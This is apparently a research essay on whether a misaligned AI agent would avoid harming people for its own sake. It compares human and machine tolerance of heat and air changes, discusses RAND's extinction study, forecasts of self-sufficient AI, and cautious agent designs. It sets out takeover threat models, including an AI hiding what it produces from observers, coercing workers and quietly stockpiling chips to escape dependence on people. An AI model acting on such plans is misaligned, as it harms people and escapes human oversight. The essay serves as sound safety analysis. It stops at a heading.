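People in hot conditions lose heat mainly by sweating, which cools them only if the sweat evaporates. A common measure of dangerous heat is therefore the wet-bulb temperature, the reading on a thermometer with a wet cloth around its bulb. Evaporation keeps this reading well below the air temperature in dry air, but in fully saturated air the two are the same and sweating no longer cools people.

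In theory, a healthy adult at rest can tolerate wet-bulb temperatures up to about 35°C. Marino (2026), in *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, contrasts this with tests on people in climate chambers, which found limits of about 30 to 31°C. Marino thinks no single threshold is adequate, because sunlight, wind, clothing, drinking water and physical work all affect how much heat a body can tolerate. According to *The existential risk space of climate change*, people died at even lower wet-bulb temperatures, under 28°C, in the European heat wave of 2003 and the Russian one of 2010.

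*Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity* used simulations to find the conditions in which a person doing very little could keep their core body temperature below 38°C for six hours. The air temperature limit ranged from 34°C at 95 percent humidity to about 50°C at 5 percent, and nothing hotter was sustainable however dry the air was. A model discussed in *How hot is too hot for people?* puts the limit at 39.5°C for a lightly dressed young adult in a room with still air and 50 percent humidity.

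TechTarget's *Data center temperature and humidity guidelines* gives the corresponding figures for computers, from the American engineering society ASHRAE. ASHRAE recommends supplying most equipment with air at 18 to 27°C. The class that includes most enterprise servers has a wider "allowable" range of 15 to 32°C, with relative humidity between 8 and 80 percent. Some tougher equipment can tolerate 45°C, but densely packed hardware needs more cooling and has an allowable maximum of only 25°C. So a room at 34°C and 95 percent humidity, which a resting person could just endure for six hours, is too hot and humid for a typical server.

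Heat could harm people before it harmed the agent, even though the server limits seem to make the agent more vulnerable. Those limits apply to the air that reaches the equipment, and operators already cool, dry and filter that air. A processor also runs much hotter than a human body, so with suitable equipment it can give off heat into air that would kill a person. People can shelter in air-conditioned rooms if they have them, but many work outdoors, and they can't air-condition the world's farmland.

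Changes to the air would affect people and machines even more differently. Air is about 21 percent oxygen, and people begin to lose consciousness when the share falls to around 10 percent. Electronics need no oxygen, and some operators keep it at around 15 percent in server rooms to prevent fires. An agent that burned gas for electricity would need oxygen for its generators, so it would have a small reason to protect the supply. But the atmosphere contains so much oxygen that even a very large industry would struggle to use up a noticeable share, so toxic gases or damage to the ozone layer are more realistic worries. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which harms skin and crops but not a computer indoors.

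### A slow side effect: the heat from using energy

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If an AI-run economy kept growing, its waste heat would eventually warm the whole planet. A capable agent would almost certainly foresee this, so the warming would be a side effect it accepted rather than an accident. But the physics is simple enough that we can compare what the agent and people would each lose.

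World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). That is an average of about 19 terawatts, or about 0.04 watts per square metre over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres. Balbi and Lingam use the same figure per square metre in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024).

The heat released by energy use hardly matters at present. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity* (2021), put the total warming influence of human activity between 1750 and 2019 at 2.72 watts per square metre, about seventy times as much. But a hundredfold rise in energy use would release just under 4 watts per square metre, about the same as the warming influence of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which they estimate at 3.93, give or take 0.47. Their best estimate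 for the warming from doubled carbon dioxide is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, although the oceans would delay much of it.

Energy supply grew by 1.7 percent in 2025. At that rate, a hundredfold rise would take about 270 years, long enough for people to see it coming and change course. At 10 percent a year, it would take 48 years. If AI systems built factories that built more factories, and energy use doubled every year, it would take less than seven years.

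People in the hottest places would be in danger by about that point. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* cites an estimate by Sherwood and Huber that 5 to 7°C of global warming would bring wet-bulb temperatures above 35°C somewhere on Earth every year. In later climate models, parts of South Asia and the Persian Gulf could occasionally reach 35°C wet-bulb with only 3 to 4°C of warming. Greenhouse gases have already warmed the planet by more than 1°C, so another 3°C would bring the total above 4°C.

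Balbi and Lingam discuss higher warming thresholds. Warming of about 6°C could cause biodiversity to collapse, and about 12°C would cause severe heat stress. With about 42°C of warming, the planet would enter a "moist greenhouse" state, in which water vapour rises high into the atmosphere and the oceans gradually escape to space. If energy use adds 3°C of warming for every 100 times today's level, these thresholds correspond to about 200, 400 and 1,400 times today's use. These multiples are rough, and they may be too high because Forster and colleagues expect the climate to become more sensitive as it warms.

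The agent would need more energy to cool its servers in a hotter climate, because the minimum energy needed for cooling rises with the temperature difference between inside and outside. To keep a server room at 25°C when it is 35°C outdoors, a perfect refrigerator would use about 3.4 percent as much energy as the servers. At 38°C outdoors, it would use about 4.4 percent. Real cooling systems use several times more than a perfect one, but offsetting three extra degrees would still take only a few percent of the agent's energy. In exchange, the agent would have a hundred times as much energy to use.

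Machines have no obvious equivalent of the 35°C wet-bulb limit. Even with 42°C of warming, when a hot day might reach 77°C, a perfect refrigerator cooling the servers would use only about 17 percent as much energy as the servers themselves. A real one would use much more, and the agent would also have to find cooling water and protect outdoor equipment. At some point, the harm to the agent from warming would outweigh the benefit of further growth. A patient agent would probably stop growing before that point, but people would have been in danger long before it stopped.

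How much an agent's energy use heats the planet depends heavily on the source. Nuclear and fossil energy add heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar panels heat the planet less because they mostly capture sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, as Balbi and Lingam point out. But panels that convert a fifth of the sunlight they receive would have to cover roughly a third of all land to supply a hundred times the energy used today. An agent that switched to solar power to keep its machines cool might therefore take over farmland, another harm to people that would not affect its machines.

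### RAND's study of three routes to extinction

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined three of these disasters in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The researchers considered how AI might exploit nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering, meaning large-scale interference with the climate. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They assessed only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try.

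Vermeer's team judged nuclear weapons the least likely to cause extinction. The world has a little over 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched them all, the team concluded that some people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter. The explosions would raise less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

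The RAND team thought pathogens were a more plausible threat, but small groups of survivors could make extinction hard to achieve. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Communities would also isolate themselves, so an AI would have to target them separately. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* reports that the team could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk and could not rule them out.

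Geoengineering was the clearest challenge to the hypothesis. The team thought ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because some people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make all of Earth uninhabitable for people.

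Vermeer says an AI would need four things to carry out any of these plans: the aim of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to get people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep going without people. According to the report, extinction would not be plausible in the three cases "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome", and Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

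That is somewhat reassuring, and it is some of the most direct published evidence on accidental extinction. The reasoning seems sound for nuclear weapons and pathogens. In an accident, nobody would be deliberately pursuing survivors into remote valleys, and people are spread widely enough that some would probably escape.

The reasoning about geoengineering is weaker for a future in which AI systems run most industry. The Sociable reports the study's explanation that producing enough gas would require hiding the production from human observers, so it could not be unintentional. This assumes that observers who noticed could stop it. If they couldn't, an AI-run industry would not have to hide anything, and might release the gases as a byproduct of making something else. It would not have to pursue survivors either, because a long-lived gas spreads through the whole atmosphere. RAND did not study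 an AI-run industry many times larger than today's.

The study also leaves out catastrophes short of extinction. A pandemic that killed more than eight billion people but left 800,000 alive would not count. An earlier RAND assessment of global catastrophic risks (2024) included disasters that would leave survivors. According to the extinction study, a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster, so a catastrophe that people survived could still lead to extinction later.

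In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory called RAND's conclusion vastly overconfident. It objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. It also argued that an AI could take control without killing everyone, just as Germany forced the Netherlands, a country of nine million, to surrender in 1940 after bombs killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The Observatory argued that an AI in control could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. A commenter partly defended the study, noting that RAND had deliberately limited its scope, and asked for a concrete method that it had missed.

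Most of this dispute is about an AI that wants power, so it has little bearing on accidents. The objection about the three methods does matter, because even if three known dangers would probably not kill everyone by accident, we can infer little from that about byproducts nobody has thought of. The Observatory gives no example of such a byproduct, so the question remains open.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux describes research into how people might gradually lose the ability to set and pursue their own goals. He did this research with Alvin Moon, who also worked on RAND's earlier extinction study. The loss could happen without any dramatic moment and might even feel convenient. An agent that gave people no weight would not be directly harmed by this, and might find its own work easier.

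### How the harms divide

The table covers only direct effects, for an agent whose goal does not involve living things. "Partly shared" means that only some forms of the disaster damage machines, or that machines can withstand much more of it than people can. Several of the shared harms would affect the agent less if it shielded itself.

| Disaster | Effect on machines | Effect on people | Kind of harm |
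|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Blast, fire and electromagnetic pulse destroy equipment and power supplies | Blast, fire, radiation and famine | Shared, except for radiation and famine |
| Collapse of power grids | Computers stop unless they have their own supply | Loss of water, heating and medical care | Shared |
| Breakdown of world trade | No new chips or spare parts, with effects over years | Shortages of food and medicine, with effects over months | Shared if the agent plans years ahead |
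| Pandemic | None | Illness and death | Human-only |
| Crop failure | None | Famine | Human-only |
| Chemical pollution | Corrosion from some substances | Poisoning from many substances | Partly shared |
| Heating of the climate | Higher cooling costs and damage at some sites | Lethal heat and failed harvests | Partly shared |
| Changes to the air | Corrosion from some gases, and less oxygen for generators that burn fuel | Suffocation, poisoning or ultraviolet damage | Partly shared |
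| Self-replicating organisms unlike existing life | Perhaps fouled cooling systems | Disease and loss of food | Human-only |
| Catastrophic physics accident | Total destruction | Total destruction | Shared |

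## How long does an AI's need for human labour protect people?

Data centres depend on people to operate the power stations, mine the ores and make the replacement chips. An agent that accidentally started a deadly enough pandemic today would therefore soon lose its electricity, even though a pandemic does no direct damage to a data centre. As long as an AI depends on human labour, many harms that would otherwise affect only people also affect the AI, so it has its own reason to prevent them.

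Suppose the agent at the chemical plant employs 200 people from the town. If solvent poisoned the groundwater, enough of them would fall ill that the agent would lose 100 days of production. This raises the agent's own stake in the groundwater from 0 to 100 in the accident model. With the same probabilities as before, the agent now tests for about 2.3 days, which cuts the chance of poisoning the town from 10 percent to 1 percent.

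### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, an AI research group, replied in a blog post that an AI that killed everyone this way would probably destroy itself too.

Power stations and grids have many parts that break, and people make and fit the replacements. The processors that AI systems run on last only about five to seven years, and the supply chain for new ones is among the most complicated ever created. Its steps are spread around the world, and a few companies dominate each one. Much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten. Engineers learn it through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have struggled to copy it.

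That supply chain still has many weak points. Besides the Dutch lithography machines and the Taiwanese factories, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists high-bandwidth memory, which only a few Korean and American firms supply.

AI Impacts considered several ways an AI might get round its need for human labour. It might learn to do all these jobs itself, but it couldn't be confident of that without trying, so it would be risking its future on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as people's would not be enough, because most people have such hands and still find the particular skills hard to learn. The AI could practise first, but people would notice an AI making its own chips much more easily than one lying about its goals. It could also persuade or force skilled workers to help, but it would need the cooperation of a great many people in many countries.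 AI Impacts concedes that these arguments apply only to an AI with long-term goals.

A commenter on the AI Impacts post objected that it made no effort to look at the problem from the AI's side. An AI that wanted to survive would treat its dependence on people as a problem to solve, and the commenter thought the post had missed some obvious partial solutions. The commenter suggested imagining what a person with the influence that AIs might soon be given, such as the chief financial officer of a medium-sized tech company, could do to help an AI run without people. Such an officer could, for example, stockpile spare chips or invest in robotics, and either would look like an ordinary business decision.

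This is a good reply about deliberate killing, because an agent that planned to kill everyone could wait until it no longer needed them. But it can't choose when an accident happens. It might release a plague by mistake while it still depended on people, and then lose everything along with them. So dependence gives an agent a reason to be careful, but doesn't guarantee that it will be careful enough.

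### When could AI do without people?

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes the point at which this dependence would end. It defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots they would need to keep copying themselves indefinitely if everyone suddenly died. The equipment must already be in place, so an AI clever enough to run a power station with robots would not count if people still ran the power stations, although Cotra allows that it might find a creative way to survive. She thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

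Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. She debated her forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk. Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10 or 20 percent chance that AI would never become self-sufficient.

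Lee and Cotra disagreed partly about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Lee pointed to the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can apply the right amount of force. Robots can dance, but it is hard to make them pick something up without crushing it. Cotra suspected that the robots' "brains" were a bigger problem than their bodies, as she thought had been the case with self-driving cars. If so, better AI would make existing robots much more useful.

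*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) gives some support to Cotra's side. It notes that warehouse work and light manufacturing don't require full dexterity, and that one company has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Lee also accepted that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

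Lee also saw reliability and repair costs as a huge obstacle. A robot might need a new elbow motor after a week, while a human body can work for decades. Six years earlier, he had visited Starship, a company whose delivery robots seemed about to appear on pavements everywhere. It has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects that repairs and thin profit margins are part of the reason.

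The number of robots at work depends heavily on how long each one lasts. Factories that made 10 million robots a year could keep 100 million at work if each lasted ten years. If each lasted a week and cost as much to repair as to replace, fewer than 200,000 would be working at any time.

Lee's other main reason was that much of the knowledge needed to make chips is unwritten. He argued that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. If an AI took as long, most of its processors would wear out before it could replace them, unless it had stored enough spares. Cotra answered that companies would already have trained AI systems on this work, because automating it is profitable, and that more intelligent systems would learn unfamiliar jobs quickly by experimenting. She also thought AI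 might skip ordinary robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agreed that a clever enough AI would probably find some way to do without human workers, but thought it might take decades.

### What robot production shows so far

Denain and Rivière, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They doubt that this pace is a reliable guide to future growth, because production is tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

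Production of humanoid robots has kept growing. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives an estimate of 19,100 shipped in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier. Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports a Chinese industry body's count of more than twice as many. Definitions may explain some of the gap, since manufacturers disagree about whether a robot on wheels is a humanoid.

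Few of these robots seem to be replacing factory workers. *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (El Diario Web, 2026) attributes 33.6 percent of use to entertainment, 27 percent to research and data collection, 12.8 percent to manufacturing and 4.9 percent to logistics. The research firm behind WAM's figures says that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 percent of shipments, but "commercial" could include robots that greet visitors at trade fairs.

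The same firm expects shipments to reach half a million by 2030. Denain and Rivière think that if robots became so useful that demand soared at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The tightest limit is the supply of precision gearboxes for the joints, which is now enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

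Lee spoke of needing 100 million to a billion robots. Even at 10 million a year, making 100 million would take ten years. Cotra thought millions might be enough if a few people helped. Making the robots would also take human labour at first. Denain and Rivière estimate that producing 10 million a year would take about 40,000 people to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Their estimate leaves out robots building robots, which could speed up production later.

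### How many people would an AI economy need?

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. In the exchange with Lee, she suggested that millions of robots and only thousands of people might one day be enough. The people would not need special skills, because an AI could watch through head-mounted cameras and instruct them through earpieces.

Lee agreed that this could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he thought it would take tens of millions of people. Robots might do 99 percent of a job and still need a person for the rest, and these jobs are spread across many places. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine, and others have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. He was unsure of the total and later said it might be millions or hundreds of millions.

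Neither had a detailed count. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole system and track one number over time: "How many humans could drop dead today without affecting the AIs?"

The number of people an AI needed would affect how careful it was about a plague. RAND's hypothetical disease, which kills 99.99 percent of people, would leave about 800,000 survivors. An AI that needed 5,000 unskilled helpers might find them among the survivors if it could reach them in time, but one that needed 50 million people could not, so it would have much more reason to prevent the disease.

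Workers' skills matter as well as their numbers. A disease that killed 90 percent of people at random would leave more than 800 million, enough for either AI if the work required no special skills. But it would kill about nine in ten of the engineers who know how to run a chip factory. An agent that needed those engineers would have a strong reason to prevent even this less deadly disease.

### Protecting workers is not the same as protecting people

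Fifty million people are about 0.6 percent of the world's population. The agent would also have some reason to protect the farmers, doctors and others who keep its workers alive, but it might lose nothing if an accident struck a region that didn't supply it with anything.

Even near its own plant, the agent could protect its workers without protecting their neighbours. It could truck in clean water for its 200 employees and leave the rest of the town to drink from the wells. It could also hire workers from elsewhere.

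The agent needs its workers' output. It might lose no work to a solvent that caused cancer twenty years later. If it expected to replace its workforce with robots within ten years, it would have no reason to protect the town's small children from lead, because they would never work for it.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a bargaining model in which an AI and humanity divide a fixed stock of resources. People need a certain share to keep working, and if they get less, the AI's output per unit of resources falls to a fraction θ of its full level. θ therefore measures the AI's independence from people, ranging from 0, where it can produce nothing without them, to 1, where it loses nothing without them.

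People's work adds a share 1 − θ of the resources, so an AI that gives their welfare no weight will give up at most that share. If the AI also has nearly all the bargaining power, people get only enough to keep them working or what they would have without a deal, whichever is better for them. That can leave them worse off than before AI existed. Workers whom the AI can easily replace with other people do even worse. When several identical groups offer the same labour, each gets only what it would have had without a deal.

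Mohseni's model is about dividing resources, but the accident model can also include θ. Suppose an agent's experiments might start a plague that would end all human labour. The chance of a plague is 0.1 without care, care works as well as it did at the chemical plant, and the agent's future production is worth 1,000 days. A plague would then reduce that value by 1,000 × (1 − θ) days.

| Share of production the agent would keep without people (θ) | Agent's own loss in days | Days spent on care | Probability of the plague |
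|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 4.6 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 2.3 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 or more | 10 or less | 0 | 0.1 |

In this example, the agent stops taking care while people still add 1 percent to its production. An agent with far more at stake would remain careful for longer. Protection could also outlast the arrival of self-sufficient AI. An AI that could survive without people, but only at a tenth of its usual output, would still lose the equivalent of 900 of its 1,000 days of production if they died.

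### Why the protection wears away

Companies have commercial reasons to make AI less dependent on people. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and equipment makers to race to automate their work as soon as AI can do it, because they could produce more, faster and at lower cost. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years. Lee was less sure how profitable automation would be. Automating a chip factory would save on salaries, but he suspected that machines already did most of the routine work and that the factory might not run much faster.

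If Cotra is right, the AI Impacts point about detection is much weaker. People would certainly notice an AI learning to run a chip factory, but they might be the ones paying for the training.

Mohseni offers horses as a precedent. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work. Farmers had good reason to keep a working horse healthy, but that reason did not apply to a horse they no longer needed.

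The same caution that leads an agent to protect its workers would also make it want to stop depending on them, even if no company wanted that. The workers might go on strike, die in a natural pandemic or decide to switch it off. Suppose the agent sees a 10 percent chance of losing its whole workforce in some way it can't prevent, and would lose 1,000 days of production as a result. Its expected loss is 100 days, so it would give up as much as 100 days of production for robots that could replace the workers completely. A risk-averse agent would give up more. Getting these robots is a form of shielding, like keeping a backup copy in another city.

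Replacing human workers would take time. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Until the replacements worked, the agent would still have a reason to avoid a plague.

Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for important physical work. If they needed only a few thousand workers, they could coerce that many or find willing helpers, and they would have little reason to protect anyone else.

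### An agent that misjudges its dependence

An agent can protect its workforce out of self-interest only if it knows that it needs one. Suppose it believes that it would lose 10 days of production to a plague, when it would really lose all 1,000. It takes no precautions, and the chance of the plague stays at 0.1. Both people and the agent would be safer if the agent understood how much it depends on human workers.

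This mistake is easy to imagine because much of the knowledge in a chip factory is unwritten, so an agent that had read every manual might not realise what was missing. Cotra expects a period when nobody is sure how replaceable the last human workers are. Trials would help, but they could miss rare failures, and a factory that had run for a month without staff might still need a person in the second year. Lee recalled that Waymo's self-driving cars could handle 99 percent of cases ten years ago, and that it was very hard to predict how long 99.99 percent would take.

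An agent might also overestimate its dependence on people, or be unsure of it. If it thought there was a 10 percent chance that it would lose everything without people, and otherwise expected to lose nothing, its expected loss from the plague would be 100 days. It would still spend 2.3 days on care, even if it could manage alone. Doubt would therefore prolong the protection, but it would also give the agent a reason to run longer trials to find out whether it needs people.

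## If a harm cannot be foreseen, can the agent tell whom it will fall on?

An agent that doubts it could manage without people has some reason to protect them, but a more general kind of doubt might protect them much better. The agent at the chemical plant skipped the groundwater test because it knew that solvent in the groundwater couldn't damage it. But if an agent can't predict what a new process will do, it is hard to see how it could know that the process won't damage it. Fear for itself should then make it wary of every unfamiliar action, which would also help protect the town.

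This is probably the best objection to the argument, because it works even if the agent gives people no weight. It requires only that the agent cannot tell dangers to itself from dangers to others.

### How much protection does this ignorance give?

Let q be the chance that an unforeseen harm to people would also harm the agent. Suppose that after the agent spends x on care, a new process has a probability p(x) of harming people in some unforeseen way. The agent would suffer in only a fraction q of those accidents, so it minimises

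x + p(x)·q·L_A.

Its effective stake is therefore q·L_A. Every such harm is shared if q is 1 and falls on people alone if q is 0. The table uses the same numbers as the original plant example, in which an accident would make the agent lose 1,000 days of production and people lose 999,000.

| q | Effective stake | Days of care | Probability of harm to people | Expected human loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
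| 1 | 1,000 | 4.6 | 0.001 | 999 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 3.9 | 0.002 | 1,998 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 2.3 | 0.01 | 9,990 |
| 0.01 or less | 10 or less | 0 | 0.1 | 99,900 |

An agent that had no idea whether it would be hurt might put q at one half. It would then take almost as much care as if it were certain to be hurt, so the objection holds for such an agent.

The objection is stronger still for an agent with more to lose. If it could lose a billion days of production in an accident, a q of one in a thousand would leave an effective stake of a million days. It would spend 11.5 days on care, as much as someone who counted the full million days that everyone loses to the accident in the example. It would stop taking care only if q fell to one in 100 million.

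### How an agent can lower q

The calculation assumes that care reduces all unforeseen harms equally, as running the new process at a tenth of its full scale might. But the agent would rather rule out only the harm to itself if that is easier, and it can often do so without finding out what the danger is.

The agent can start from rough knowledge of what machines and bodies can withstand. It could guess that, of a thousand unknown compounds, many more would poison a living cell than corrode a sealed processor. It can also move its processors a few hundred kilometres from a chemical plant, since most accidents there are local, whatever their cause.

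Keeping a copy at another site lowers q in the same way, but it doesn't help against a danger that spreads to both sites or a software fault that the agent has copied into the backup.

The agent can also run a trial on something it can spare. Suppose a new process has a 10 percent chance of giving off emissions that harm people, and half of such emissions would also damage circuits. The agent hangs a spare circuit board in the exhaust for a day. If this test would detect 99 percent of the emissions that damage circuits, a clean result lowers q, the chance that a harmful emission would also damage circuits, from 0.5 to about 0.01. The agent now expects to lose only about half a day of production by going ahead, so it stops testing.

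The clean result also lowers the chance of harm to the townspeople from 10 percent to about 5.3 percent, because it rules out most of the emissions that would have hurt both them and the agent. But the expected human loss is still about 53,000 days, compared with fewer than 2,000 if the agent had taken general precautions at a q of one half. The agent tested the circuit board instead because that took one day rather than almost four.

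So the objection holds only if the agent cannot tell whom the harm will fall on and general precautions take less effort than finding out whether it is itself safe.

### Three unfamiliar actions

In a physics experiment that might destroy the Earth, q stays close to 1, so people get the full benefit of the agent's caution for itself. The agent can't lower q with a trial on a spare copy, because running the trial would mean running the experiment.

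An agent that rewrites its own code puts itself at risk first. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, because an improved AI would threaten the original much as a very capable AI threatens people. In Salib's example, people train an AI to make paper clips, and it comes to value bending metal into the right shape. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting instead. The successor makes more paper clips, but it fails by the original's standard, and the two now compete for metal.

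Making exact copies wouldn't necessarily solve this. If the AI's goal is to maximise the amount of metal it bends itself, a copy with the same goal is a competitor. Salib considers faster hardware a safer improvement, although running much faster might also change an AI's priorities. The caution would last until the AI could reliably give a successor its own goals. Salib expects AIs to recognise the danger before they can improve themselves, and to learn how to align a successor last. He therefore predicted that progress would stall for a time at roughly human level, at least if the decision were up to AIs. AI has kept improving since then, but people still decide to build the new models, so this is a poor test of what an AI would choose.

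People might benefit from this kind of caution, because it would give them more time to respond. But the agent would check only whether its goals survived the rewrite. Suppose its training had also left it with a habit it didn't value, such as reporting chemical spills. If a rewrite removed that habit, the agent would have no reason to restore it.

The objection is weakest when the agent releases a new organism. Living things mostly feed on and infect other living things, so the agent can expect the organism not to damage its hardware, even if it can't predict which species the organism will infect or what disease it will cause. It can test this by sealing a spare server in a chamber with the organism. While the agent still depends on human labour, q for a deadly organism could be close to 1. Once it doesn't, q could be close to 0, even if the agent knows nothing else about the organism.

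### Agents that assume the worst about anything new

New actions can turn out well or badly, so an ordinary agent doesn't treat every one as a threat. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. If it tries either action, it risks hell, and if it tries neither, it gives up the chance of heaven. No learning method can guarantee a good result here without further assumptions.

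An agent cannot safely find out which harms would fall on it by trying everything. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that explore enough to guarantee that they will eventually act optimally in any environment a computer could simulate. They proved that, with probability 1, such an agent will end up destroyed or so incapacitated that it can no longer bring about its own destruction. The proof assumes that no course of action yields almost perfect reward forever.

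Cohen and colleagues also show why a more ordinary agent might stop exploring. In their example, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. A new action either gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. At first the agent sees a 25 percent chance that the new action already gives 1. Trying it once is worth 0.5875 on average, which is better than 0.5. But if the agent tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99 percent sure that the action will never give a reward, so trying again is no longer worthwhile. The agent becomes cautious because of its own expected gains and losses, and harm to anyone else would not affect its calculation.

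*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a much warier agent. It has many possible models of the world and gives each a probability based on what it has seen. At every step, it takes the most probable models, adding them until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95 percent. For each plan, it finds the lowest reward it would expect for itself under any of those models, and it chooses the plan for which that reward is highest.

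Suppose an event has never happened, such as the agent poisoning a town. Alongside the true model of the world, the agent has a variant that is identical until the event happens, after which the agent's reward is zero forever. The agent's observations can't count against the variant, because both models have made the same predictions so far. If β is high enough, the variant stays in the set that the agent considers. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either picks another plan or lets a mentor decide.

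The agent is pessimistic only about its own reward. It avoids poisoning the town because it can't rule out that doing so would ruin its own future, so the design produces something close to the caution that the objection predicts, without any concern for the town. An ordinary agent would multiply the probability of such ruin, q, by its stake, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent acts as though q were 1 for any event that has never happened before.

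The mentor can be a human or a policy that people already know to be safe. A very pessimistic agent would never try anything new by itself, so the mentor shows it what can be done. The agent hands the decision to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while the probability of handing over falls towards zero. But the mentor can still cause the event, so the design protects the town only if the mentor can be trusted not to poison it.

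The guarantee has other conditions. The true model must be among those the agent considers, its real rewards must always stay above some small positive amount, and a computer with limited time and memory must be able to recognise the event from the agent's history. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is then at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w),

where w is the belief that the agent initially gives to the true model, and c is how plausible the frightening variant is compared with it. Suppose w is 0.01 and c is 0.1. With β at 0.95, the formula gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing. With β at 0.99999, it gives 99 percent. Cohen and Hutter note that a period of mentor-led practice could raise w considerably. Even so, the full agent would need far too much computation to build.

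Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) propose a simpler version in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. The agent's actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes they could fall as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and much to lose. If its expected future reward drops to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

The agent will never be the first to cause an event if L is large enough, but the L required doubles with every extra bit in the shortest program that can recognise the event. An event that takes 100 bits to specify would need an L of around 10^30 or more, and a precise test for "this poisons a town" might be much longer. A higher L also lets the agent hand over to the mentor more often. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent can't be computed exactly and that it avoids harmless novelty too. The agent might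 also build a successor without the same restrictions, and the mentor might be unable to stop it.

Other designs plan for the worst case too. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes agents that face "Knightian" uncertainty, which they should not average away with probabilities. Such an agent chooses the policy whose worst acceptable outcome is best. This could also make it avoid an unfamiliar action that would probably harm only people, as long as it still considered its own ruin possible. But if the agent could show that its hardware was safe, its worst case would no longer include its own ruin.

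All of these designs are evidence that self-interest *can* produce general caution. They are much weaker evidence that a misaligned agent would have it, because the designers had to build in the pessimism and, in Cohen and Hutter's design and its successor, supply a trustworthy mentor. Plaut and colleagues' agent also relies on a mentor. It asks the mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations and applies the answers to similar ones, which lets it learn safely and ask less and less often.

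### The value of waiting

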